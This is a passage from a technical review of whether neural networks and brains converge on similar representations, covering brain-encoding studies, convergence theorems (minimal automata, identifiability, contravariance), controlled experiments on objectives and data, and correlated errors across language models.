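| Matching 400 million images with captions (CLIP) | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Recognising objects in 4 million indoor scenes | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Reproducing the same indoor scenes | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The first three networks had different objectives but nearly equal scores. The fourth had much the same objective as the first, but its V4 score was less than a third as high. Details of the training may have differed too, but the pattern suggests that training on varied photographs matters more than the training objective. This counts against the claim that the task produces the similarity, but only if "task" means the training objective alone.

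In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) compared over 600 networks with eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. Similarity to the brain rose with training data, computation and network size, most strongly with data, but levelled off on every set of recordings. Architecture mattered a great deal when training data were scarce. CORnet-S, a recurrent network whose design imitates the visual system, matched the recordings well after little training, while Vision Transformers lagged. With more data the gaps shrank, and Vision Transformers could overtake CORnet-S.

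Networks with different designs converge in the sense that they approach a similar level of brain similarity. Gokce and colleagues raised that level slightly by training networks on brain recordings as well as labelled photographs. For one small Vision Transformer, the average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, and the gains usually carried over to recordings not used in training. But its accuracy at classifying photographs fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Both changes are small, but accuracy fell with every design they tested. If the most accurate solution were also the most brain-like, training networks to be more brain-like should not have reduced their accuracy.

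Different brains also resemble different networks. Networks that are more accurate on ImageNet are more similar to the primate brain. By contrast, *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* (2023) reports that shallow networks trained without labels to tell images apart match mouse visual cortex best. Mice and primates need vision for different things and have different amounts of brain to devote to it.

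### Why a good prediction may mean little

A wide layer computes thousands of different functions of an image. A linear map takes weighted sums of these functions, and with enough varied functions it can approximate many others, including a voxel's response, even if the brain computes that response quite differently. Testing on new images prevents a map from succeeding by memorizing, but the map can still predict responses that the brain computes in another way. In Gokce and colleagues' study, a linear map had 230 million weights on average, across all the responses it predicted. Increasing the amount of brain data used to fit the maps raised scores more than any change to the networks did, so an encoding score depends partly on how much brain data was used.

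A network can predict brain responses well without having learned any ordinary task. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (2026) describes networks that were trained only to predict fMRI responses and rivalled the best networks trained on visual tasks at doing so. Since several kinds of training lead to good predictions, good predictions are weak evidence about which kind of training resembles the brain's history.

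*High-level visual representations in the human brain* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that late visual areas have representations similar to those of large language models. *Monkey See, Model Knew* reports the same kind of comparison in four people and six macaques, using 1,000 captioned photographs. Language models predicted responses in visual cortex about as well in the macaques, which have no language, as in the people. The similarity may therefore come from information that captions and visual areas both carry, such as which objects are present, rather than from an effect of language on human vision.

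*Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) compared 14 convolutional networks with human fMRI data using representational similarity analysis. The networks fully captured how early visual areas represent real objects, but not how later areas do. For artificial objects, they did not fully capture either. These results held across different architectures and types of training. Artificial objects are a useful test because they engage the same brain areas but are unlike the photographs that networks usually train on.

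### "Only Brains Align with Brains"

Höfling and colleagues tested whether standard scores can distinguish between networks. They used fMRI recordings of ten people watching more than 1,000 three-second videos and divided the visual cortex into 19 regions. They compared 47 networks with each region by both RSA and linear predictivity, using the layer that matched best on separate data.

V-JEPA 2, which learns from video without labels, had the highest scores overall. VGGT, which reconstructs three-dimensional scenes, and CLIP were close behind, although the three networks differ considerably in design, objective and training data. To decide when a gap was too small to matter, the researchers repeatedly resampled the ten people and computed the range that contained the top network's average score 95% of the time. They counted any network within this range as tied with it, and most regions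 had several ties. On linear predictivity, the best networks predicted a person's responses at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every region, which left no room to improve on that measure.

Höfling and colleagues then added a stricter test, based on how similar a region in one person's brain is to each of 19 regions in another person's. V1, for example, is most similar to the other person's V1, less similar to neighbouring regions, and least similar to distant ones. They call a region's 19 similarity scores its alignment pattern. These patterns were highly consistent from person to person and differed between regions. In six of the 19 regions, the alignment patterns also resembled the pattern of physical connections in scans of 1,065 other people more than chance would predict.

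The researchers made the same list for each network, using its best-matching layer in place of the brain region, and correlated it with the human list. For every network, the correlation was lower than the agreement between people. Networks with tied scores had quite different patterns, and the top-ranked V-JEPA 2 networks did badly in most regions. On linear predictivity, the layers of these networks predicted V1 and later areas about equally well, but a good model of V1 should not predict the later areas, which respond to more complex features.

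The result shows that similar scores can hide large differences, but passing the test requires more than shared content. A network layer that combined everything in V1 with everything in V4 would fail. Whether such a layer counts as a different solution depends on whether the brain's division of labour between regions is part of the solution or only one way of arranging it. The data are also limited to ten people and one set of short videos.

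Höfling and colleagues suggest that brains and networks may both develop a general-purpose code suited to the strong statistical regularities of natural scenes, then use it for different computations. This limits what we can infer about tasks from their similarity. Höfling and colleagues also cite Linsley and colleagues (2025), who report that better performance no longer makes networks more similar to the brain. This should not happen if harder tasks always narrowed the range of solutions.

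### Replies from brain modellers

Yamins and Nayebi argue that flexible linear maps cannot explain the match between networks and brains, because early layers best predict early brain areas and late layers best predict late ones. If a wide layer could predict anything, this order would not appear. They add that single units sometimes match single neurons, which a linear map does not require. Units early in trained image networks respond to edges at particular angles, much as many V1 neurons do, although nobody designed them to.

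The evidence on order is mixed, however:

- Raugel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between a layer's depth and the time at which it best predicted MEG, but of only 0.38 between a region's distance from V1 and its best-matching layer.
- *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) reports that networks with one architecture could have similar encoding scores and very different layer orders, depending on their objectives and data. Many lost the brain-like order as they grew, although CLIP's improved.
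- St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks directly on fMRI from V1 to V4. A network with a separate branch for each area did not need a hierarchy to predict them.
- *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* describes a kind of stitching with a brain in place of the first network. When the researchers translated fMRI activity into the activations of an image classifier, its later layers worked best as the entry point even for V1. Noisy recordings may simply carry too little detail for the early layers.

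Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. The dimensions common to many networks were also the most similar to the human brain, which links brain similarity directly to convergence between networks. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions barely changed its RSA score with the brain, which suggests that the similarity is coarse, like that between image and text models. *Representation Biases* (2026) gives a reason for caution, because networks represent some features much more strongly than others regardless of their importance, and the strong features dominate such comparisons.

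### Language models and the language areas

In a typical study, people in a scanner listen to stories or read text, and researchers predict their fMRI responses from a language model that processes the same words. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 such studies and concluded that they support the Platonic representation hypothesis. Antonello and colleagues, for example, found that prediction improved with the logarithm of model size. Merlin and Toneva found similarity between models and the brain's language regions that the models' skill at predicting the next word could not explain.

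Two other studies in the review weaken the case that similarity grows with capability. Larger models have longer activation vectors, which give the linear map more inputs. Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width, and found that the larger models' advantage in brain similarity shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, roughly a child's experience of language, was about as similar to the brain as models trained on billions. Evidence on training for many tasks is also mixed. Aw and colleagues found that training models to follow varied instructions raised similarity by 6% on average, but Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit when they compared models of equal size.

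### What brains add to comparisons between networks

Comparisons with brains make it less plausible that convergence comes from copied designs or shared hardware, because engineers did not copy brains the way they copy successful networks, and brains do not run on the chips that favour certain designs. But these comparisons are less precise than comparisons between networks, because noisy recordings and fitted maps make it easier for networks to score alike for different reasons. The best-supported conclusion is that networks trained on varied natural images share a broad layout with the visual cortex and develop it in a partly similar order.

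Shared data remain a possible explanation, since people produced the data that most of these networks learned from. Raugel and colleagues' everyday photographs came from public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet, so people chose many of the subjects and framed them for human eyes. People also wrote the text that trains the language models researchers compare with human brains. A network could therefore become brain-like by learning what people notice and write about, without the task forcing any particular solution. The satellite and cell images come closest to removing this human influence. Networks trained on them did become more similar to the brain, but less so than the network trained on everyday photographs.

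## What has been proved about convergence

A theorem can show that all systems meeting its conditions must be similar, including any built in some new way, whereas measurements can only show that existing networks and brains are similar. Researchers have proved several such theorems. In each one, part of the conclusion comes from the task and part from assumptions about the system that solves it.

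### Minimal automata

The clearest case concerns finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time. Each has a fixed number of states, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the symbol, and some states that count as "yes". Its language is the set of strings that leave it in a "yes" state. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two automata that recognise the same language with as few states as possible are identical except for the names of their states.

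For example, suppose the task is to answer "yes" when a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Two strings are equivalent for this task if adding the same symbols to the end of both always gives them the same right answer. The strings 0 and 11 are equivalent, but 1 and 11 are not. All strings fall into two classes, even and odd. An automaton that reached the same state after an even string and an odd one would get one of them wrong, so it needs at least two states. A correct automaton with exactly two states must start in the even state, stay in its current state on a 0 and switch states on a 1.

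Another automaton could count the 1s modulo 4. It has four states, 0 to 3, and answers "yes" in states 0 and 2. It gives the same answers as the two-state machine on every string, but its state also shows whether the number of 1s is divisible by 4, which the task doesn't require. Merging state 0 with 2 and state 1 with 3 turns it into the two-state machine. Any automaton for this language can be reduced to the two-state machine by removing the states it can never reach and merging the rest in this way. The task therefore determines which distinctions every solution must make, and assuming the automaton is minimal rules out any others.

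The theorem also requires a task that specifies the correct answer for every possible string. If the test strings never contained a 0 after a 1, two different two-state machines would answer them all correctly, one that stays in the odd state when it reads a 0 and one that switches out of it.

Neural networks usually work with probabilities and match each other only approximately. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies machines closer to this situation. These machines, called transducers, have hidden states, receive actions and produce outputs that may be random. One example, which resembles the parity machine, has two states and outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on while it receives the action "continue". A four-state transducer behaves identically.

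Whether convergence survives depends on the kind of transducer:

- With no restrictions, it can fail completely. Cifuentes proves that some simple behaviours have no single implementation to which all the others reduce, even approximately.
- Linear transducers represent their state as a point in a vector space and update it by linear maps. The smallest ones for a given behaviour are the same up to an invertible linear map. If two behaviours are close enough, their smallest linear transducers also match, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour.
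- In a predictive transducer, the state holds no information about future outputs beyond what the past inputs and outputs already give. Each behaviour has a unique smallest one, but a tiny change in behaviour can alter it substantially. In one example, the difference in behaviour shrinks towards zero while the mismatch between the machines never falls below one half.

In the last case, convergence fails because two machines that behave almost identically on average can still make very different predictions after a rare sequence of events. Convergence holds if the measure of difference gives every possible sequence full weight, however unlikely. These results apply to neural networks only if the networks contain such machines. Cifuentes cites experiments that found predictive machines inside Transformers, but knows of none that found linear ones.

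### Three informal pressures

None of the three reasons Huh and colleagues give for convergence is a theorem, but each resembles part of the argument about automata.

According to the multitask scaling hypothesis, training on more tasks leaves fewer workable representations, because each training example and objective adds a constraint. Training a language model on varied text amounts to training it on many tasks. However, a set of solutions can shrink without its members becoming more alike. The constraints also apply to outputs, so they may not fully determine the representation. In the earlier example of a network that reproduces two numbers, perfect performance did not determine how far the representation stretched along each number, and more examples would not have changed that.

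According to the capacity hypothesis, a larger network is more likely to come close to the best representation because it can express more functions. This assumes that there is a single best representation and that it is roughly the same for different objectives. For automata, extra capacity alone has the opposite effect, since only a machine with spare states can count modulo 4.

Huh and colleagues accept that two networks could compute the same function with different internals, and that a billion-parameter network has room for a needlessly complicated solution. Their simplicity bias hypothesis is that deep networks tend towards simple solutions anyway, even without an explicit penalty such as weight decay. Simplicity thus has the same role in their argument as minimality has for automata. A capable system without this bias would not have this reason to converge. Huh and colleagues restrict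 their argument to systems that perform many tasks well, because a system with one narrow purpose may do better with shortcuts.

### A world in which convergence is provable

Huh and colleagues also prove that certain learners converge in an idealised version of their world of events and records. In this version, each way of recording is one-to-one, so an event always gives the same record and different events give different records.

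The learners are contrastive. Each receives pairs of records, some from events that happened close together in time and some drawn independently at random, and learns to tell the two kinds apart. It does so using only the inner product of the two records' representations. A pair (*a*, *b*) has probability P(*a*, *b*) among the nearby pairs and P(*a*)P(*b*) among the random ones, so the best evidence is the ratio of the two. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

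PMI(*a*, *b*) = ln [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*)P(*b*))]

With enough data and perfect training, the inner product of any two representations equals their PMI plus a constant.

Suppose that 25% of events are sightings of a gull, 40% are views of a beach, and a nearby pair consists of a gull and a beach with probability 0.20. If the two were unrelated, this probability would be 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio, ln(0.20/0.10) = ln 2, or about 0.69. If a second learner receives a different word for each event, the probabilities stay the same because the relabelling is one-to-one. Both learners therefore get the same PMI for every pair, so their representations have the same geometry.

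The result changes if the descriptions lose information. Suppose crows also make up 25% of events but appear with a beach in only 5% of events, which gives a PMI of ln 0.5, or about −0.69. If the writer calls both gulls and crows "bird", the word appears in 50% of events and appears with a beach in 25%. The PMI of "bird" and the beach is ln(0.25/0.20) = ln 1.25, or about 0.22. The learner that sees pixels associates gulls with beaches and crows with other places, while the learner that reads words associates both weakly with beaches. Each has learned its own data perfectly, so more data would not close the gap. Real captions lose information in this way, which fits the finding that image and text models are more similar when the captions are more detailed.

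In this proof, the PMI values come from the task in the broad sense, because they are facts about which events occur together. The agreement between learners also depends on one-to-one records and on the contrastive objective, whose optimum is PMI by design. The world must also be "smooth enough", because inner products cannot reproduce every possible table of numbers. Huh and colleagues present PMI as only one candidate for the representation that networks might share.

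### Why neighbours could match when distances do not

Learners in that idealised world agree on all distances, whereas real image and text models agree more reliably on which inputs are neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) proposes a statistical model that would produce this pattern. In this model, each object has a short list of attributes that is the same for all networks. Each network gives every attribute its own direction in activation space and its own strength for each object. It represents an object as the sum of its attributes' directions, weighted by these strengths, plus noise.

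If the directions are nearly at right angles and the noise is small, the inner product of two objects depends almost entirely on the attributes they share. Suppose each object has four attributes, with strengths between 0.4 and 0.6, so that each shared attribute adds between 0.16 and 0.36 to the inner product. Two objects that share three attributes have an inner product of at least 0.48, and two that share one have at most 0.36, so every network will place the first pair closer together than the second. But the first pair's inner product could be 0.5 in one network and 0.9 in another. A pair that shares two attributes could have an inner product anywhere from 0.32 to 0.72, so it may be closer than a pair that shares three in some networks but not in others. Bangachev and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

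The model assumes that all networks use the same attributes, so it assumes much of the convergence from the start. In support of this assumption, the researchers report that features extracted by sparse autoencoders are often more similar between image and text models than the original activations are. The model also gives a reason, based on network size and not on the task, why wider networks could be more similar. A space with more dimensions has room for more directions that are nearly at right angles, which reduces interference between attributes.

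### The contravariance principle as a theorem

Cao and Yamins stated the contravariance principle for networks of a fixed size, but did not define mathematically how hard a task is or how alike its solutions are, so the principle could not yet be proved. Yamins and Nayebi supply these definitions for networks whose layers alternate weighted sums with the ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU.

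The comparison between two networks uses the values *z* that each layer computes before the nonlinear function. As before, weak alignment means that a linear map plus constants relates the values of two layers, and strong alignment means that their individual units match.

The theorem concerns only "used" units. A ReLU unit is used if its value *z* is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and if the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. A unit that is never positive contributes nothing, and one that is never negative only passes on a weighted sum, so a network needs neither as a nonlinear unit. The difficulty of a task for a given layer is *m*, the fewest used units with which a network of the same broad architecture can solve the task to a given accuracy.

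The first theorem assumes that two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, and that their used units switch on and off at distinct boundaries. Every used unit in the first network's earlier layer then has its own match in the second network. If the layer has *d* units, the share of matched units is at least

*m* / *d*

If every network of that architecture needs at least 90 of a layer's 100 units to solve the task, at least 90% of the units match.

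The proof relies on the bend in the ReLU at zero. Suppose network A has two units with values *z*₁ and *z*₂, and network B's two units have the same values rotated by 45 degrees, (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2. Before the ReLU, the layers are weakly aligned. If *z*₂ is held at 1 while *z*₁ varies, network A's next layer bends where *z*₁ = 0, while network B's bends where *z*₁ = −1 and *z*₁ = 1. A linear map cannot move a bend, so no linear map turns one next layer into the other. If the next layers are weakly aligned, then the bends must coincide, and so must the units.

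The bound depends on the width of the layer as well as the task. Widening the layer from 100 units to 1,000 leaves the minimum of 90 used units unchanged but lowers the guaranteed share to 0.09. The networks could still match on many more units, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Nobody has measured *m* for a realistic task. Yamins and Nayebi expect *m*/*d* to be moderate or high in real networks, partly because adding capacity to language models keeps improving their predictions. They suggest estimating it by pruning networks or retraining narrower ones.

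### Zippering

The first theorem derives a stricter kind of similarity from weak alignment, but does not explain why two networks would be weakly aligned. A second set of theorems assumes weak alignment only at the last layer compared, and two networks with identical outputs meet this condition at the output layer.

Yamins and Nayebi call the effect "zippering", after a pattern that Thobani and colleagues found in networks similar to AlexNet that differed only in their random seed. Before each nonlinear step, the layers of two networks were nearly linear transformations of each other. The nonlinear step made them much less so, and the next weighted sum restored the close linear relationship.

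The proof works backwards from the last layer. If two networks compute the same values there, each has its own formula for those values in terms of its previous layer. In minimal networks, where no unit duplicates the work of others, two formulas that give the same values almost always have the same units. The previous layers are therefore strongly aligned, and the same argument applies to the layer before.

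"Almost always" allows for some exceptions. For example, a network could contain several layers that each do something but together change nothing. If an engineer inserted such a block early in one network and late in another, the outputs would be the same but the layers would not correspond. Yamins and Nayebi prove that in minimal networks any such exceptions occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights.

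These theorems together depend on four assumptions about the networks:

- The networks have some linear equivalence already, at two adjacent layers for the first theorem and at the last layer for zippering.
- They are minimal in the sense required by the zippering proof. This is a stronger condition than having many used units, and nobody has established it for large trained networks or for brains.
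- They have the same broad architecture and the same kind of nonlinear function. The researchers extend the results to networks of different depths and widths, but still compare them layer by layer.
- Training does not lead to the exceptional weights. Zero volume means zero probability only if training has no tendency to pick those weights, and trained weights are far from a random sample.

Real networks are never exactly equivalent, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions. In the zippering version, the mismatch at the last layer can grow by some factor with each layer backwards. If that factor were 2, the bound on the squared mismatch would grow about a millionfold over ten layers, and it would be too loose to be useful unless the last layers matched almost perfectly. They have not yet calculated these factors for standard architectures.

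For Transformers, the theorems give strong alignment for units inside the blocks but only weak alignment for the residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its results. This may explain why some unit-by-unit comparisons of vision Transformers found little alignment. Even strong alignment doesn't guarantee a high score on RSA or CKA. If one network has ten copies of a unit and the other has one, a linear map can compensate, but the distances between inputs differ.

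The conclusion that convergence between artificial networks and brains is "probably inevitable" depends on assumptions about brains as well as on the difficulty of the tasks. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because they save energy. They also distinguish their result from the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns networks that learn different tasks in the same world. They consider the support for that hypothesis mostly empirical.

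### When equal outputs fix the representation

Another group of theorems concerns how far a network's outputs determine its representations. In statistics, a model is identifiable if its behaviour determines its parameters. Neural networks are not identifiable in this sense, because swapping two neurons along with their weights leaves the output unchanged. But their representations may still be identifiable up to some simple transformation.

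Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove this for a family that includes most language models and image classifiers. In these models, the last layer gives the input *x* a representation *f*(*x*), and each possible answer *y*, such as a token or a class, has its own vector *g*(*y*). The probability of an answer is

P(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)) / (sum of exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*′)) over all answers *y*′)

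Suppose that two models, with representations *f* and *f*′, give exactly the same probabilities to every answer for every input. The proof has three steps:

1. Take two answers, *y*₁ and *y*₂, and divide their probabilities. The sum in the denominator cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is (*g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₂)) · *f*(*x*). The second model must have the same value.
2. If the representations have *M* dimensions, repeat this for *M* pairs of answers. This gives *M* equations, which in matrix form are *L*ᵀ*f*(*x*) = *L*′ᵀ*f*′(*x*). Each column of *L* and *L*′ is the difference between two answers' vectors.
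3. If both matrices are invertible, solve for *f*′(*x*). The result is *f*′(*x*) = *A* *f*(*x*), with the same matrix *A* for every input.

Suppose the representations have one dimension, there are two possible answers, and the log ratio of the answers' probabilities is 2 for some input. One model could have *g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₂) = 1 and *f*(*x*) = 2, while the other has *g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₂) = 4 and *f*(*x*) = 0.5. The second model's representation would then be a quarter of the first's for every input.

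Step 3 requires a diversity condition, which is that enough answers have sufficiently different vectors. GPT-2 chooses between about 50,000 tokens and has at most a few thousand dimensions, so it meets the condition easily. Roeder and colleagues also found that real models came closer to linear equivalence with more data, larger networks and further training.

The task determines only the probabilities, which are the same for both models if both predict perfectly. The two representations are linearly related because the output layer combines *f*(*x*) and *g*(*y*) only through an inner product. The earlier layers can have any architecture, but the proof doesn't cover their internal representations. The linear map can be any invertible one, so two models can satisfy the result and still have a low CKA.

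### When nearly equal outputs do not

Separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that models with close but not identical outputs need not have similar representations at all. They measure the difference between two models' probabilities by the KL divergence, which is zero if the models agree exactly. Standard training minimises the same kind of difference, between the model's probabilities and the data.

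The construction uses two models that arrange the same answers differently. In each model, every answer has a vector with its own direction, and each input's representation points closest to the vector for the right answer. The second model assigns the same directions to different answers, so no linear map turns one model's representations into the other's. As the answer vectors get longer and the representations stay fixed, both models become more certain of the same answers, and the KL divergence between their output distributions approaches zero.

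| Length of the answer vectors | KL divergence between the models | Similarity of representations (mean CCA) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The KL divergence is insensitive to differences on answers to which both models give very low probability. Suppose two classifiers each give a photograph a probability of 0.9998 of showing a cat. The first gives "dog" 0.00019 and "ship" 0.00001, and the second swaps these two probabilities. The KL divergence is only about 0.0005, but the models' probabilities for both unlikely answers differ by a factor of 19. The first model may represent the cat nearer to dogs, and the second nearer to ships.

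Trained networks can also have almost the same test error but dissimilar representations. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two dimensions in the last layer, to plot the results. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one run and between cars and horses in another. The two runs had almost the same test error measure (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean CCA was only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between them was 1.13, so the models were not close in the sense of the theorem. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar probabilities and more similar representations, though the theorem does not guarantee this. The networks' design and training may therefore push them toward similar representations in a way that low error alone does not.

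*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) restores the guarantee by using a stricter measure of closeness. It compares the models' logits, which are the scores *f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*) before conversion into probabilities, and proves that if the logits are close enough on average, the mean CCA between the representations must be near 1. The logit distance for the cat photograph above is about 4.2, so it reflects the disagreement that the KL divergence misses.

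If no probability in either model falls below some minimum τ, the squared logit distance is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes this factor at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.001 would allow a squared logit distance of about 23,000, so the bound is of no practical use for a language model. The researchers also prove that no much better bound of this kind exists.

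They tested the consequences by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, students that minimised the KL divergence had an accuracy of 0.480 and a mean CCA with the teacher of 0.515. Students that matched the logits had nearly the same accuracy, 0.493, but a mean CCA of 0.763. On a set of bird images, the KL students named the birds as well as the teacher did. But a simple classifier did barely better than chance at reading attributes such as crest colour from their representations, although the teacher's representations contained these attributes. Two systems can therefore perform a task about equally well and differ in what a simple classifier can read from their representations.

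### Earlier layers, and agreement without truth

All of these identifiability results concern the last layer. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, extend them to earlier layers, on the condition that the rest of the network roughly preserves distances. If the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + *L*, and two networks compute the same function overall, then their earlier representations match up to a rotation, reflection or shift. The remaining error is at most

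*c* × √(2*L* + *L*²) × Δ

Here *c* and Δ are constants that do not depend on the network. The error is zero if *L* is zero, but it rises quickly as *L* grows. A distortion of 1% makes the square root about 0.14, and 10% makes it about 0.46.

In the example of the network that reproduces two numbers, the runs differed in geometry because their output weights did not preserve distances. If the weights had preserved distances exactly, both runs would have had the same representation up to a rotation or reflection. The task is the same in either case, so the condition on the weights removes the difference. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is hard to test in a real network, though several common training techniques push networks towards it.

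Nelson and colleagues also separate two claims that the Platonic hypothesis combines. A representation is statistically identifiable if every training run arrives at the same one, up to some simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if the runs arrive at the actual factors that produced the data. Image classifiers that all relied on background colour could agree perfectly with one another and still miss the shapes of the objects. To get from the first claim to the second, they assume that the process that turns the underlying factors into data also roughly preserves distances, and that the network reconstructs the data perfectly. Checking the first assumption for photographs or text would require knowing the underlying factors.

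## Separating the task from the data, the objective and the training method

To find out how much of the similarity between networks' representations comes from the task, researchers need networks that differ in only one respect. Two vision models from different laboratories may differ in layers and size, but both probably learned from ImageNet or web images, by gradient descent, with one of a few objectives. If their representations match, any of these could be the reason.

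A single-factor experiment changes one factor, such as the objective, and keeps the images, architecture and training procedure the same. If the networks become less similar, the objective was producing some of the similarity. A representation determined by the task alone would change only if the task changed.

### The training objective

A similarity score depends on the inputs used to compute it, so two networks may look alike on one set of photographs and different on another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) tested this with 64 vision models and 23 image datasets. Thirty of the models had learned from labels, 20 from images alone, and 14 by matching images with text. The paper calculated linear CKA for every pair of models on each dataset, then correlated the scores from one dataset with those from another. The correlation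 is high if the pairs that are most alike on flower photographs are also the most alike on satellite images.

Similarities between models on one dataset correlated with their similarities on another at 0.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.12 across pairs of datasets. The training objective affected this correlation most. Similarities among models trained on images alone carried over best from one dataset to another, and those among models trained with labels carried over relatively poorly. Convolutional networks and Transformers did not differ significantly. Wide models could appear similar on every dataset by chance, but the objective had the same effect when the researchers measured similarity with RSA, whose chance level stays near zero.

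The models in these groups also differed in other ways; for example, only image-text models had trained on billions of images. Ciernik and colleagues therefore picked six models, one for each objective in each of two architectures, ResNet-50 and a large Vision Transformer. The pattern was the same in both architectures. But the training data still differed, because the image-text ResNet-50 had learned from 400 million captioned images and the other two ResNets from ImageNet. So among the ResNets, only the comparison between training with and without labels isolates the objective. The experiment also measured whether the ranking of model pairs stayed the same, so it doesn't show how much changing the objective reduces similarity.

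The same study tested whether models that do equally well on a dataset represent it alike. On most datasets limited to one kind of thing, such as flowers or pets, pairs of accurate models had similar representations, but on ImageNet many accurate pairs had dissimilar ones. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs offer more clues, such as backgrounds, and so more ways to classify them accurately. This fits poorly with the idea that broader tasks leave fewer workable representations, although naming the objects in ImageNet is still a single task.

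### The training data

To isolate the effect of the data, Ciernik and colleagues compared four convolutional architectures, each trained with labels once on ImageNet and once on the scene images of Places365. Similarities among the four networks trained on Places365 were more consistent across datasets than those among the four trained on ImageNet. The researchers suggest that a narrower set of images restricts the possible solutions more. The evidence is weak because four networks make only six pairs, and the labels changed along with the images, from objects to scenes.

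Bansal and colleagues ran a less demanding test when they stitched together networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10, because both parts contained the same kinds of photograph.

Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, controlled the data more closely by generating them synthetically. Each example had two versions, like an image and its caption. Some features appeared in both versions, some only in the first and some only in the second. The label was a nonlinear function of a fixed number of features, so the researchers could replace shared features with unshared ones without changing how many the label depended on. They also scrambled the second version with a reversible function of adjustable complexity. They then trained a separate network on each version to predict the label and compared the two networks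 using CKA.

The highest similarity between any pair of networks fell as the label came to depend on more unshared features. When the label depended mostly on shared features, making the second network deeper made the two more similar, presumably because a deeper network could undo more of the scrambling. When it depended mostly on unshared features, extra depth still improved prediction of the label but no longer increased similarity. The correlation between similarity and performance was strong when the two versions held the same relevant information, but its median fell towards zero as the number of unshared features increased. With more than three unshared features, the correlation was sometimes negative.

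A similar pattern appeared in real data. The researchers trained Transformers of various depths on images of digits paired with recordings of people speaking them, where the image and the recording each identify the digit. The correlation between similarity and performance was 0.94 for the image networks and 0.97 for the audio networks. On four video datasets about emotion, sentiment, humour and sarcasm, where words, faces and voices carry different information, the correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.53.

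Another experiment used the Wikipedia images and captions from the test of the Platonic hypothesis, but corrupted them by deleting characters and replacing pixels with noise. With 5% corruption, better language models had representations more similar to DINOv2's. With 25%, some better models were less similar to DINOv2 than worse ones. This is a weaker test because corruption removes shared information without adding any that is unique to one version.

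These results support a limited form of convergence, in which networks become alike to the extent that their data contain the same relevant information. The argument from convergence predicts this if "task" is understood broadly. Convergence of this kind gives no reason to expect that a system with different data will develop the same representation just by becoming more capable.

### Agreement on wrong answers

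Researchers cannot retrain the largest language models with one factor changed, but they can examine the models' mistakes. If a question has one right answer, two models that both know it must agree, however they were made. If models became alike only by approaching the truth, they should agree mainly where they are right, and their mistakes should be scattered, because nothing about the truth makes one wrong answer more likely than another. When models make the same mistake, something else must explain it, such as training text that repeats a misconception, a shared design, or the question itself.

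In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. On HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

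These chance levels are too low, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose 70% of wrong answers to a question go to one option and 15% to each of the other two. Two unrelated models that both get it wrong will then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15², or about 54%, not 33%.

Kim and colleagues also found more agreement between models from the same company, but the difference was only 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. On HELM, accuracy had a larger effect than company. Their fitted equation predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Models with different names can also be related in undisclosed ways. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

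Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also report that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Their score, CAPA, compares observed agreement with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

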